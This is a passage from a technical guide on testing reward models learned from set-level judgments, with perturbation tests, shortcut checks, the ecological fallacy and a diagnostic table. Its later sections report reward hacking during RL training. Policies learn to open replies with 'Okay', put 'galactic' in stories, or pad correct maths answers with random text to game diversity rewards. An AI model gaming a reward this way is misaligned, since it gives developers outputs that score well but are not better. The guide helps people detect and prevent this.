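| Pooling method | AUC on sets | AUC on single items |
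|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL had the highest AUC on sets but was close to chance on single items. Similar gaps occur with real images. *SGPMIL* (2025) reports that three earlier methods were at chance on single patches in one collection of tissue images.

A model can also be accurate on single items but inaccurate on sets. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, points out that if a model wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative set, it is 99% accurate on those items but wrong about all of those sets.

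GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the most useful item-level measure is how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one within a prompt. A random sample may contain too few flawed answers to measure this. If 5% of answers are flawed, 200 random answers contain about ten flawed ones, whereas labelling every answer in 50 batches known to contain a flaw finds at least 50. If each of those batches has eight answers and exactly one is flawed, guessing would rank the flawed answer worst in about six batches, so a model that does so in 25 is clearly doing better than chance. The developer still needs a random sample to estimate how often the model flags sound answers in ordinary use.

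This test doesn't apply to judgments about variety, because a single output has no correct label. Testing the rewards by changing one output in a set works for both kinds of judgment.

### Change one output and ask again

The developer removes, duplicates or replaces one output, asks the judge again, and compares the change in the verdict with the predicted change. In the table, $r_i$ is the output's value, $n$ is the size of the set, and $\bar v$ is its mean.

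| Assumed rule | If the developer removes output $i$ | If the developer duplicates output $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Falls by $r_i$ | Rises by $r_i$ |
| Mean | Changes by $(\bar v-r_i)/(n-1)$ | Changes by $(r_i-\bar v)/(n+1)$ |
| Best member | Changes only if $i$ is the sole best | No change |
| At least one flaw | Changes only if $i$ has the only flaw | No change |
| Number of distinct ideas | Falls by 1 if no other output has the idea | No change |

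For yes-or-no labels, the prediction is a probability. Take the earlier set of three answers with flaw probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the reviewer has reported a flaw. Under noisy-OR, the chance that the set still contains a flaw without the first answer is

$$\frac{1-0.7\times0.9}{1-0.4\times0.7\times0.9} = \frac{0.37}{0.748} = 0.49$$

In 100 sets like this one, the reviewer should still report a flaw in about 49, give or take 5. If it reports flaws in 80 of them, the model is probably attributing the flaws to the wrong answers, or the answers share their flaws.

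The developer also needs to resubmit some unchanged sets. Judges contradict themselves and react to the order of a list, so a change in the verdict counts as an effect only if it is larger than the usual change when the same set is judged again. Cheng and colleagues used a large-scale version of this test when they replayed auctions to check credit rules for search adverts.

### Change the set size and the companions

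Per-output rewards fitted on sets of one size should predict verdicts on sets of another size. If 5% of answers are flawed, independently of one another, 19% of sets of four and 56% of sets of sixteen contain a flaw. If reviewers report flaws in 19% of the small sets but only 40% of the large ones, they may be missing flaws in the large sets, or the flaws may cluster in the same sets. Planting known flaws in the large sets would distinguish these explanations.

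In another of Raff and Holt's tests, a set is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item. Negative training sets have one or two items of a single kind, but negative test sets have 35 to 40. The graph network's AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.000, which suggests that it had learned to count items instead of checking for both kinds. TransMIL, which failed the marker test, scored 1.000 on this one.

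The way a developer assembles sets can accidentally create a shortcut. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) describes a case with CT scans. To estimate the best possible accuracy, the researchers averaged only the relevant slices of positive scans but at first averaged all the slices of negative scans. Slices from different parts of the body look different, so a classifier could separate the two groups by position alone. The researchers removed the shortcut by taking negative slices from similar positions.

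### When the topic predicts the verdict

Suppose reviewers label 200 batches, each containing eight answers to one prompt. Of the 100 batches on law, 95 contain exactly one flawed answer and five contain none. Of the 100 on geography, five contain exactly one flawed answer and 95 contain none. A model with maximum pooling can fit these labels using only the topic, by giving every law answer a flaw probability of 0.95 and every geography answer 0.05.

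This model labels 95% of the batches correctly. It flags all 800 law answers, of which 95 are flawed, and passes all 800 geography answers, of which 795 are sound. It therefore labels 890 of the 1,600 answers correctly, or 56%. It can't distinguish the flawed answer in a batch from the other seven.

Other item-level measures can hide the problem. With noisy-OR, the same shortcut gives law answers a flaw probability of only 0.31, so the model classifies every answer as unflawed. Its accuracy is still 94% because few answers are flawed, and its AUC over all answers is 0.74 because most flawed answers are about law. Only the AUC within prompts, which is 0.5, shows that the model has learned nothing about the answers themselves.

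Under GRPO, equal rewards within a batch give no training signal. The result is worse if the model detects the topic from the wording of the answers, because law answers with fewer legal terms then get higher rewards and the policy learns to avoid legal terms instead of flaws.

An easy check is to train a second model on the prompts alone. In this example, it would also reach 95% set-level accuracy, so that accuracy is no evidence that the reward model uses the answers. It also helps to ask reviewers how many answers in each batch are flawed. The maximum-pooling model predicts 7.6 flawed answers per law batch, while reviewers would find about one. *On Learning from Label Proportions* (2014) proves that if the members of each set are drawn independently and some mild conditions hold, a model that predicts the proportion of each label in a set accurately enough must also have a low error on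 single items.

The most direct check is to shuffle all 1,600 answers into new batches of eight and have reviewers label some of the batches. Almost every new batch contains a law answer, so the maximum-pooling model predicts a flaw in 99.6% of them. Only 40% contain a flaw, and the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 41%. A model that had learned to detect flaws would stay accurate. Reviewers need to label only a few dozen of the new batches to reveal a difference this large.

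### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy, a term from social science, is the mistake of inferring individual relationships from group data. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave the classic examples, using the 1930 US census. Across nine regions, the correlation between the share of Black residents and the share of people who couldn't read was 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between the two traits was 0.203. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changed sign, from −0.619 across regions to 0.118 across individuals.

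Robinson's formula explains how this happens. Let $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ be the shares of the variance in $X$ and $Y$ that lie between groups. Rearranged, the formula gives the individual correlation as

$$r = \eta_X\eta_Y\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

In the batch example, let $X$ be whether an answer is about law and $Y$ whether it is flawed. Every batch has one topic, so $\eta_X = 1$ and the second term is zero. Most of the variation in flaws is within batches, so $\eta_Y$ is 0.26. The correlation between batch averages is 0.90, but the correlation across individual answers is $0.26\times0.90 = 0.23$. If the batches were formed at random, the correlation between batch averages would also be about 0.23, because answers on the same topic would no longer be grouped together.

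*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) describes how the segregationist candidate George Wallace got more votes in North Carolina counties with more Black residents in the 1968 presidential election. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White voters in the counties with more Black residents supported Wallace more strongly than white voters elsewhere.

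Group data can recover the average behavior of each type of person if, after controlling for known differences between groups, that average doesn't depend on the group's make-up. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on data where they knew the true answer, and all of them tended to overestimate racial differences in voting. Developers can reassign answers to batches at random, which analysts can't do with voters and counties.

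### Watching three measures during training

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail during training, because the policy produces new kinds of output and learns to produce whatever scores well. At regular checkpoints, the developer should compare the average item reward, the judge's verdicts on sets of fresh outputs, and an item-level measure that training never uses, such as human labels on a small sample. The prompts and set size should stay the same across checkpoints, so that changes in the measures come from the policy.

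*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) shows why the outside measure matters. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling replies and on short stories. When they trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell.

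| Benchmark score | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | With penalties, best | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A person who labels outputs one at a time could miss both patterns, because neither is a flaw in a single output. A judge who reads ten stories together would immediately notice the repeated "galactic".

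The remedy turns these set judgments into per-output rewards. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 responses together and looks for repeated habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can then add one penalty, and a smaller model subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for every penalty that applies. The system drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it any more, so the reward changes with the policy. The method can't penalise a habit until it finds it, and "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this didn't prevent further exploitation.

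Policies exploit diversity rewards too. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school maths problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look varied. Multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the prompt didn't fix this, because the model then added random text that was superficially related to the prompt. The problem didn't occur when a reward model scored the whole response, instead of a program checking only the final answer.

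*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewards diversity only in correct solutions and gradually reduces its weight, because on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. This stops the model from trading correctness for variety, but a correct answer followed by random text would still earn the diversity reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives diversity credit only to responses above a quality threshold that depends on the prompt. It also penalizes the wrong language, formatting errors and excessive length, and the length penalty directly addresses padding.

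For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) increases the advantages of images that are both good and unusual by multiplying them instead of adding a bonus, so that neither reward dominates the other. A KL penalty is simpler but can hold back learning. *iADD* (2026) found that such a penalty reduced exploitation but gave worse results than its own method without one. It compared diversity at equal reward, and reward at equal diversity. Developers who compare remedies should do the same, because a remedy can appear to preserve diversity just by slowing training.

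### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Planted scores don't come back, even without noise | The sets don't determine the scores, or the code is wrong | Compute the rank of the membership matrix |
| Planted scores come back, but the model predicts real verdicts poorly | The aggregation rule is wrong, or the judge is inconsistent | Resubmit unchanged sets, then change one output |
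| Accuracy is high on sets but near chance within prompts | A feature shared by the whole set predicts the verdict | Train a model on the prompts alone, then regroup at random |
| Removing a sound answer changes a "contains a flaw" verdict | The judge reacts to order, length or companions | Repeat the original set in several orders |
| Predictions get worse as sets grow | The rule handles size wrongly, or reviewers miss flaws in long sets | Plant known flaws in sets of several sizes |
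| Most advantages are zero | Every output in the group has the same reward | Check whether the reward depends on the output or only on the set or prompt |
| Item rewards rise but the set judgment doesn't | The rewards are out of date, or GRPO's mean subtraction cancels part of them | Recompute the rewards on current outputs and inspect the advantages |
| Item rewards rise but the independent measure falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Read the highest-scoring new outputs together and look for repeated habits |
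| The set judgment rises but the independent measure falls | The policy is exploiting the set judge | Look for padding, gibberish and off-topic text, and have a second judge score whole responses |
| Single outputs look good but sets look alike | One pattern has spread across prompts | Count openings, words and themes over many prompts |
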